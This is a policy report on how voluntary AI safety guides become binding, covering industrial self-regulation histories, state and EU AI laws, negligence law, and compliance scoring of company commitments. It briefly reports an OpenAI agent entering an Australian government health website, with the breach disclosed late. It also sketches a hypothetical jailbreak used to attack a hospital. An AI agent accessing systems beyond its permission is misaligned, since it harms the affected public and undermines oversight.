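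These are attacks on an AI system. A developer could fully meet a security baseline and still release a model that helps novices make biological weapons. The baseline also wouldn't cover when a developer should halt a release or how it should treat its data workers. It overlaps most clearly with companies' own safety frameworks in protecting model weights from theft.

The standard also exempts academics who build and test systems purely for research and will not deploy them, according to the entry for the Slovenian edition at iTeh Standards (2026). Because the exemption is for academics, it does not obviously excuse a company for neglecting the security of an unreleased model.

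The AI security code is therefore good evidence that a guide can become a standard in AI, and that this can take less than a year. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AI safety, because security engineers already had decades of agreed practice to draw on, whereas the people who test models for dangerous capabilities still disagree about methods.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little about its reputation while its competitors were having accidents.

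The American chemical industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Nash observes that trade associations adopt such environmental codes in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

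The codes required certain practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each chose its own target. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a firm might have satisfied this by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently fell short but had never done so.

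Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected executives to shame the laggards at meetings and companies to learn better methods from one another, while others expected poor performers to join to improve their reputations and then do as little as possible.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, the government database to which American plants have reported their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

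King and Lenox first weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a ton of methanol does less harm than a ton of arsenic. They based the weights on the spill sizes that trigger emergency action under American law, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. A plant improved if its emissions fell relative to the estimate from one year to the next.

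Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Measured by the gap between actual and expected emissions, the difference was 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox compared firms and 0.021 when they compared plants. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In a stricter analysis, which looked only at how a firm's record changed when it joined or left, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better.

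They also found that large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, as were firms with high emissions for their sector. The finding on emissions fits the sceptics' prediction that poor performers would join for protection, although such firms also had the most to learn.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox raise one possible explanation, that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a guide could raise standards among firms that never signed up, yet look like a failure in a simple comparison of members with non-members.

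### Pollution, accidents and certification

The slower improvement is hard to interpret because the firms that joined were not a random sample. A company might have joined because it was already struggling to reduce its emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

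Their method relies on a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow as a whole. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then belong to a member firm for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so its emissions would be a fairer test of the programme.

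On this basis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out nearly four years of decline. The exact figure is uncertain, however. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper on a smaller sample, found that membership had no effect on average, and that it raised air pollution relative to plant size by 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. None of these average estimates suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

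The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction.

This impressive number depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-members' rate, which seems high. A second method, which matches members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gives a reduction of only 0.66. Both methods indicate that the programme reduced accidents, but the true reduction may well be nearer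 the smaller figure.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and companies can prevent many accidents through more attentive management. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little from emitting less because the law did not regulate several of the chemicals. This suggests that members followed the parts of the guide that were already in their financial interest.

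The association, by then the American Chemistry Council, later tried to fix the programme by making third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. One possible reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have an excellent one but set unambitious targets. It is also possible that certification had a benefit too small for these studies to detect.

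Policymakers admired Responsible Care all the same. When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, reported the pollution findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative replied that the UN summit in Johannesburg that year had recognised the programme as one of the world's leading initiatives. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the American commission of inquiry recommended that the oil industry copy the programme. Praise from policymakers is evidently weak evidence that a guide works.

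The programme may also have benefited its members in a way unrelated to emissions. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Protecting the industry's reputation was one of the programme's purposes, and it could do that without reducing pollution. An AI industry guide could likewise reassure the public about every company that signs up, including the careless ones.

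### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they shared a reputation, since another serious accident anywhere could have ended the industry. They set up much stronger mechanisms to protect that reputation than the chemical companies did.

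INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who know where managers might be cutting corners. It rates each plant and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives. The operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating can raise a company's premiums even if nothing has gone wrong.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, judges it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use the book to explain that Responsible Care lacked what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". For INPO, this was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can shut a plant down. INPO had twice given the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the Commission inspected the plant and ordered it to close, so operators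 knew that ignoring INPO could lead to a shutdown.

Rees's conclusion is persuasive, but it rests on one industry's history. There were no comparable nuclear operators outside the scheme, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that nearly all firms in other concentrated industries tend to adopt such a programme at once, which makes its effect hard to identify. They could study Responsible Care partly because so many chemical companies never joined.

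### What separated the successes from the failure

The best-supported condition for a voluntary guide to become a benchmark is that someone outside the industry can impose consequences. British ministers could legislate when manufacturers kept shipping default passwords, and the nuclear regulator could close a plant. Responsible Care had no such backing in its early years, and studies comparing its members with non-members found no reduction in pollution. But those studies cover only one weak programme, and nobody has compared two similar programmes, one with penalties and one without. The claim that penalties would have made Responsible Care effective, which King and Lenox offer as a hypothesis, therefore still depends on the British and nuclear histories.

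Whether compliance benefits a company financially is probably just as important. Comparison studies of the same industry under the same programme found fewer accidents but no less pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this difference to costs, but they did not test that explanation separately. If they are right, AI companies will readily follow advice that also protects their business, such as guarding model weights against theft, and will be slower to follow advice that delays a profitable release.

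Independent checking has a mixed record. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. INPO's history supports him, but the two certification studies do not. The most likely explanation is that inspections work only when they examine something that matters and a bad result has consequences for the company. Britain's device law relies on manufacturers' declarations instead of outside testing, and it is too early to say how honest those declarations are.

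Precise wording helped the British code, and surely helps explain why its guideline on passwords became law while the one on resilience did not. The NIST framework shows that a vaguer text can also succeed if a court or an agency interprets it. Each of these lessons rests on a single case, as does the lesson that a recognised standards body helps. ETSI gave the British code an international audience, but the NIST framework gained its legal standing without going through ETSI or any similar body.

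INPO may also have benefited from having few members and from government regulation that limited competition among them. Only the nuclear history provides evidence for this. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete fiercely, and a company that delays a release for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Finally, someone has to be able to measure the outcome. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but they could do this only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

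## How can a voluntary guide acquire legal and commercial force?

Since 2024, legislators have tried several ways of bringing best practice into AI law. The wording matters, because a statute can mention best practice and still leave a company free to ignore it. Courts, large customers and insurers can also give force to a guide without a statute.

### A general reference to best practice: California's SB 53

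California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, including how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

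The act does not define "industry-consensus", but its full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains a clue. The legislature declared in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". Legislators evidently thought that leading companies could create a best practice by adopting it, without a vote or a standards body.

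If adoption is the test, METR's count of what companies' frameworks contain may be better evidence of consensus than any guide. For instance, a company whose framework set no conditions for halting development could point to others in that count that also set none. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are also strong candidates, since they describe what several of the largest developers do, but relying on them would let those firms decide for themselves what the consensus was. The Partnership on AI's guidance has broader backing, but civil society groups and universities helped to write it, so a lawyer could argue that their agreement with some companies is not an industry consensus.

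A developer can describe a best practice in its framework without having to follow it, if it words the description carefully. The act obliges a company to comply with its own framework, not with every practice that the framework discusses. A company that writes, "We consult the Frontier Model Forum's reports when we design our tests," can read the reports and reject all of them. But if a company writes, "Outside experts red-team every frontier model before release, as the Partnership on AI recommends," and then skips the outside experts, it has broken its own framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

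The legislature's own staff read the bill similarly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and leaves developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. According to the committee, amendments had already removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

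SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary guide binding, but only on a company that chooses to write the guide into its framework. This gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. A company can also remove an inconvenient promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, though a company could commit several violations.

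Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that a law should require reasonable safeguards outright. It also proposes letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting, draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments, and hold companies to the resulting standards. If an agency adopted a voluntary guide's practices in this way, they could bind companies that had never endorsed the guide.

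SB 53 has a stronger mechanism for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the document instead of the state rules. After that declaration, meeting the document's standards counts as compliance, and failing to meet them is a violation. A document that was voluntary under federal law would therefore become enforceable in California against any developer that opted in. Only federal documents qualify, so the state could not designate the Partnership's guidance or the Forum's reports.

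### Naming a guide: Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado each enacted a defence that refers to NIST's work by name. Only the Texas one is in force.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), effective from 1 January 2026, bans several AI practices, such as developing a system that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit a crime. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework of the same kind.

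The reference to NIST therefore matters only in some cases. A company whose red team finds the problem has a defence whether or not it followed the NIST profile, but if its compliance office finds the problem in a routine review, the company needs to show that it followed the profile or another recognised framework. The Berkeley profile might qualify, but the statute gives no test of recognition. The Partnership's guidance has a weaker claim because it lists practices for particular kinds of release and is not a general system for managing risk.

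The defence also protects companies less than Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches, which lets a company use its security programme to defeat a lawsuit by customers. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas chapter, so the defence does not help a company that an injured person sues for negligence. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days to fix the violation before suing. Many of the bans cover only intentional conduct, and a developer that follows NIST's profile is unlikely to have intended to violate them.

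Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the content of the defence by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas. British ministers avoided this by referring to one dated edition of the standard for connected devices.

Colorado's 2024 act, which covered AI systems that help to make important decisions about people, went further on paper. It gave companies a defence if they met two conditions. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a company had to discover the violation, for example through red-teaming or an internal review, and cure it. The company also had to be otherwise following a recognised framework. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, the act or the attorney general had to designate that framework.

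No company ever used that defence, because Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on telling people when software has influenced a decision about their job, loan, housing or similar matters, and on letting them ask for a human review. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care, and with it the framework defence. The firm advises companies that built a compliance programme around the defence to keep the programme as "sound governance", though "the statute no longer rewards it".

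The replacement law applies from 1 January 2027, but its enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI sued over the original act, and a federal court order agreed by both sides bars the attorney general from acting on violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. A company that had spent money on NIST's framework only to qualify for Colorado's legal defence would have lost that defence even though no one had found fault with the framework.

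### A code with a legal role: the European Union

The EU has given its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice much firmer legal standing. Independent experts drafted the code in a process organised by the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

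Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The code carries less weight than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption of compliance. A company that follows the code has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the argument can still fail. The code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

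Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign breaks no rule and faces no fine for refusing, but it must explain its own methods and show that they meet the Act's requirements. A signatory can instead point to measures that regulators already know. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. When the Commission sets a fine for breaking the Act, it must also consider any commitments the company made under a code, and a non-signatory may have none. Such fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15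 million, whichever is higher.

The EU code comes closest of these arrangements to making a voluntary text a benchmark of practice. A regulator judges companies against it, and companies that depart from it face extra work and scrutiny. But the Act provided for the code before anyone had written it, so the code's standing does not show that an independent guide could earn the same role on its merits. The Act also gave the Commission power to fine these providers only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how serious the consequences of refusing the code are.

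### A voluntary standard before a law: Australia

In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, a set of ten "guardrails" for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The first version focused more on users than on developers. The department wrote that the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like", so a company that adopted it early could hope to be ready when the law arrived.

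In October 2025 the department replaced the ten guardrails with simpler guidance containing six practices, and that December the government set aside its plan to make similar guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings. The mandatory rules that ministers announced in November 2026 would apply only to frontier AI companies and impose six duties, some of which resemble the earlier guardrails.

| Proposed duty for frontier companies (2026) | Nearest guardrail in the 2024 standard |
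|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Protect AI systems and govern data |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Set up a risk management process |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Test models and monitor systems in use |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | No separate guardrail |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Publish an accountability process |
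| Respond to updated standards and rules | No separate guardrail |

Four of the six duties recognisably resemble parts of the 2024 standard, but the resemblance is so general that almost any two safety documents would share it. Independent evaluation is much more demanding than testing one's own system. The standard's guardrails on human oversight, telling people when they are dealing with AI, letting people challenge decisions and consulting those affected have no counterpart in the announcement. Most of the organisations that the 2024 standard addressed would have no duties under the new plan.

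The plan's immediate cause was an incident, not the voluntary standard. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, and the company did not tell the government until September. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* describes the proposed regulator as a response to that breach. Piper Alderman traces each of the six duties to a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister in October. The voluntary standard may have influenced the committee, but anyone who followed the 2024 text to prepare for legislation was preparing for a different law from the one now proposed.

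The plan could still give future guides a legal role. Ministers expect the regulator to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute "as global standards evolve", according to their joint statement in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A duty to respond to updated standards could give legal effect to a document written outside Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review also suggested a criminal offence for a company that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm its model then causes. A court would then need a way to decide which steps were reasonable, and prosecutors and defendants would both have a reason to cite a guide. No bill exists yet, so the wording could easily change.

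### What four American measures check against

Several other American laws and bills concern regulation, audits or certificates for AI developers. In November 2026, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, listed New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the states' more concrete measures. His list did not include the two Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Measure | What it provides for | What it checks against |
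|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Oversight by the state, with no compulsory outside audit | Mainly the developer's own published framework |
| SB 315, Illinois, audits from 2028 | Annual independent compliance audits | Apparently the developer's legal duties and its own framework |
| SB 813, California, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies that certify developers | The certifying body's own plan, once the attorney general had approved it |
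| AB 1405, California, in its 2025 version | A state register of AI auditors | No safety standard, only rules for the auditors |

None of the four makes a best-practice guide the test. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer. Americans for Responsible Innovation describe it as requiring reasonable protections and forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court would have needed a reference for what was reasonable. But the governor and legislators agreed on amendments that brought the final law close to SB 53, which removed most of the opportunity for a guide to serve as that reference.

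SB 813 would have given voluntary guides the most legal and commercial force. A certifying body could have adopted an existing guide as its test, and the bill as introduced would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Companies would then have had a strong financial reason to meet the guide, but also a reason to look for the certifier with the easiest test.

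### Industry custom and the standard of care

A guide can also matter in court without any statute. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of the standard of care, and that this caused their injury. To decide what a reasonable company would have done, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do.

Custom is important evidence, but it does not settle the matter. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Four years earlier, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand agreed but still found the tugs at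 fault, because an adequate set was cheap and the danger was obvious. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The famous sentence oversimplifies the facts. The trial judge had found that almost all such tugs had radios, often because the captains bought their own. The rule has nevertheless lasted. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats compliance with custom as evidence of care, and departure from it in a way that increases risk as evidence of negligence, but treats neither as conclusive.

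A guide sets out what its publisher recommends, so it is poor evidence of custom, which is what companies actually do, if nobody follows it. The Frontier Model Forum's reports are descriptive, which makes them hard for an auditor to apply, but a court might find a description of what leading developers do more informative than a charity's recommendations. The Partnership's guidance could still be used to show that developers knew about a danger in 2023 and that a practical precaution was available.

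### A hypothetical case

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each offer a frontier model through an API. In both cases, a criminal gets past the model's safeguards using a trick that has been circulating online, and with its help he breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down. Surgeons cannot open a patient's scans, and she is seriously injured as a result. She sues the developer.

Both companies would first argue they owed her no duty, because she was not their customer and a criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument, which might end many cases. We assume here that the court rejects it.

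Birch had ignored the Partnership's guidance by giving outside evaluators no access before release and not monitoring its customers for misuse. The patient's lawyer would show the jury that the Partnership calls its lower tier of recommendations "suggested minimum practices", and would call an expert to testify that Birch's competitors follow them. Birch would reply that the guide is voluntary, that Birch never agreed to follow it, and that the practices are only suggested. The jury could accept either argument, but evidence of its competitors' practices would hurt Birch more than the guide alone.

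Even if the jury finds Birch careless, the patient must also prove that this carelessness caused her harm. If outside evaluators routinely try that trick, she can argue that they would have found the weakness and that Birch would have fixed it. If the trick appeared only after the release, the missing evaluation made no difference. She would then have to rely on the lack of monitoring and show that, with monitoring, Birch would have noticed the attack in time to stop it.

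Alder had followed the guide. Outside evaluators tested the model, and Alder fixed the problems they found and monitored use after release. This is good evidence of reasonable care, and many juries would probably find it sufficient. But the patient could use *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the guide was out of date.

Her lawyer might also use Judge Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a new filter would have cost Alder $500,000 a year, that without it the chance of such an attack was 1 in 100 each year, and that an attack would cause $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If the filter would have stopped half of the attacks, it would have saved an average of $1 million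 a year, twice its cost. On these invented figures, a court could find Alder negligent even though the guide never mentioned the filter.

In a real case both sides would dispute the numbers, and hardly anyone can estimate the probability of a rare AI disaster with confidence. This makes a guide more attractive to a court, because checking whether a company followed recognised practice is easier than calculating the risk.

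Alder could not escape liability by showing that it had complied with SB 53, because the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", according to the text in AGORA. Birch would not automatically lose for breaking its own safety framework. American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what it thought prudent, not as the legal standard.

No court appears to have used an AI safety guide as evidence of the standard of care for a foundation-model developer, but cases that could give courts the chance to do so are now being filed. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, challenging its design choices and safety testing. Many such cases settle before a court decides what a reasonable developer would have done, so a clear ruling could take years.

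### Companies that misstate their practice

A company can also give a guide legal force by claiming to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". If a developer advertises that it meets the Partnership's guidance and does not, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive. The Commission must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, but it does not need to show that the guidance is wise or that other companies follow it.

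The nearest precedent concerns data security. Wyndham, a hotel company, told customers that it protected their information with "industry standard practices". Hackers got into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details for more than 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission sued Wyndham for deception and unfairness. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the unfairness claim to go ahead, and the company later settled.

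In the same ruling, the court rejected Wyndham's complaint that it had received no fair warning of what the law required. The court pointed out that the Commission had published a guide to data security for businesses in 2007. The guide made no particular practice compulsory, but it advised against many of the practices that the Commission accused Wyndham of. The court treated this voluntary guide as part of the warning a company should have noticed. A government guide on AI safety could plausibly serve as such a warning too. A private body's guide would carry less weight, because the court was asking whether the company could have foreseen how the Commission would read the law.

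A developer can avoid deception claims by saying very little. SB 53 removes this option for large frontier developers by requiring them to publish a framework and prohibiting any "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with it. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but a developer that made such a statement can still be penalised separately for failing to follow its framework.

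### Contracts and insurance

A large customer can make a voluntary guide binding by writing it into a contract. The US Department of Defense does this with NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of recommended security requirements for contractors' computer systems. NIST cannot punish a contractor for ignoring the publication, but a contractor that fails to meet the requirements under contract can lose the work, and one that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud case. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had not met such requirements in its contracts with the Department of Defense and NASA.

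A government or a large bank could require an AI supplier to follow the Partnership's guidance in the same way, though no major public contract appears to do so yet. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, which suggests that such terms are beginning to matter. A small company has less bargaining power and usually accepts the developer's standard terms when it buys access to a frontier model.

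Government contracts can also weaken legal requirements. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal customer could therefore raise the standard for its suppliers, or agree to terms that displace part of the California law.

Insurers can apply similar pressure. They can ask an applicant whether it follows a certain practice, and charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. The nuclear operators' insurer, for example, takes inspection ratings into account. A company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, even though no law had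 required the manufacturer to use multi-factor authentication.

AI insurance is starting to develop in this way. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. Companies that lose this cover have a reason to show that they manage the risk, so that they can buy it back. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against that standard. The insurer's standard becomes the benchmark, at least for its customers, and a guide from the Partnership or the Forum would matter only if the insurer borrowed from it.

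Insurance will probably do more to reduce everyday failures than the severe risks that concern the Forum. An insurer can learn from thousands of claims how often a customer-service bot gives costly advice, and can reward the practices that prevent it. It has no comparable record of models helping to make biological weapons. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An insurer that caps its cover well below $1 billion would pay the same for a $1 billion loss as for a $100 billion one, so it has little financial reason to insist on the precautions that would prevent the larger loss.

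## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

A customer, insurer or court can hold a company to a guide only if somebody can tell whether the company followed it. Researchers have already had trouble telling whether AI companies kept their promises to governments, because their scoring, though detailed, relies mostly on documents the companies wrote themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

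In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
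5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The 2023 text included no way to check whether companies kept their commitments, whereas the joint commitment of autumn 2026 calls for an external auditor. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

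They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt that a company either satisfied or did not. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked separately whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team. A company scored zero on an indicator if they found no adequate evidence.

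The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and their scores for individual companies support the lower figure. But public documents are also the least reliable guide to conduct here, because a company may have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company had published something relevant on each of the three questions, so companies did not have to stay completely silent.

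Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, the highest of the eight commitments, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. This gave each of them four of the 30 points, which is more than a third of the marks for a company with a total of 36.7%. Vague wording also made some scores less meaningful. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

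The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, against about 40% for the other ten. The gap probably has more to do with the Forum's admission rules than with its help to members. The Forum admits only developers of frontier models, who already publish long technical documents about them, and the researchers looked for evidence in those documents. The Forum does publish technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. Membership also earned most of the six one indicator directly, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but the gap is about ten indicators.

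A year after the first commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and reporting publicly. The researchers' own findings largely agree, which is mildly reassuring, though both exercises relied on what companies chose to say.

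The companies had promised to publish evidence only for the sixth commitment. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its commitments without writing about them. Scores may also be too high, because the researchers could not check whether the published descriptions were true.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to develop frontier safety frameworks. This promise is easier to check, because a company that keeps it produces a document. METR had three detailed policies to compare in 2024 and twelve by December 2025.

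Twelve counts only the companies that published a framework, so it isn't a compliance rate, which would also have to include the signatories that published nothing. Some important developers still have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists four among the nine companies it covers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

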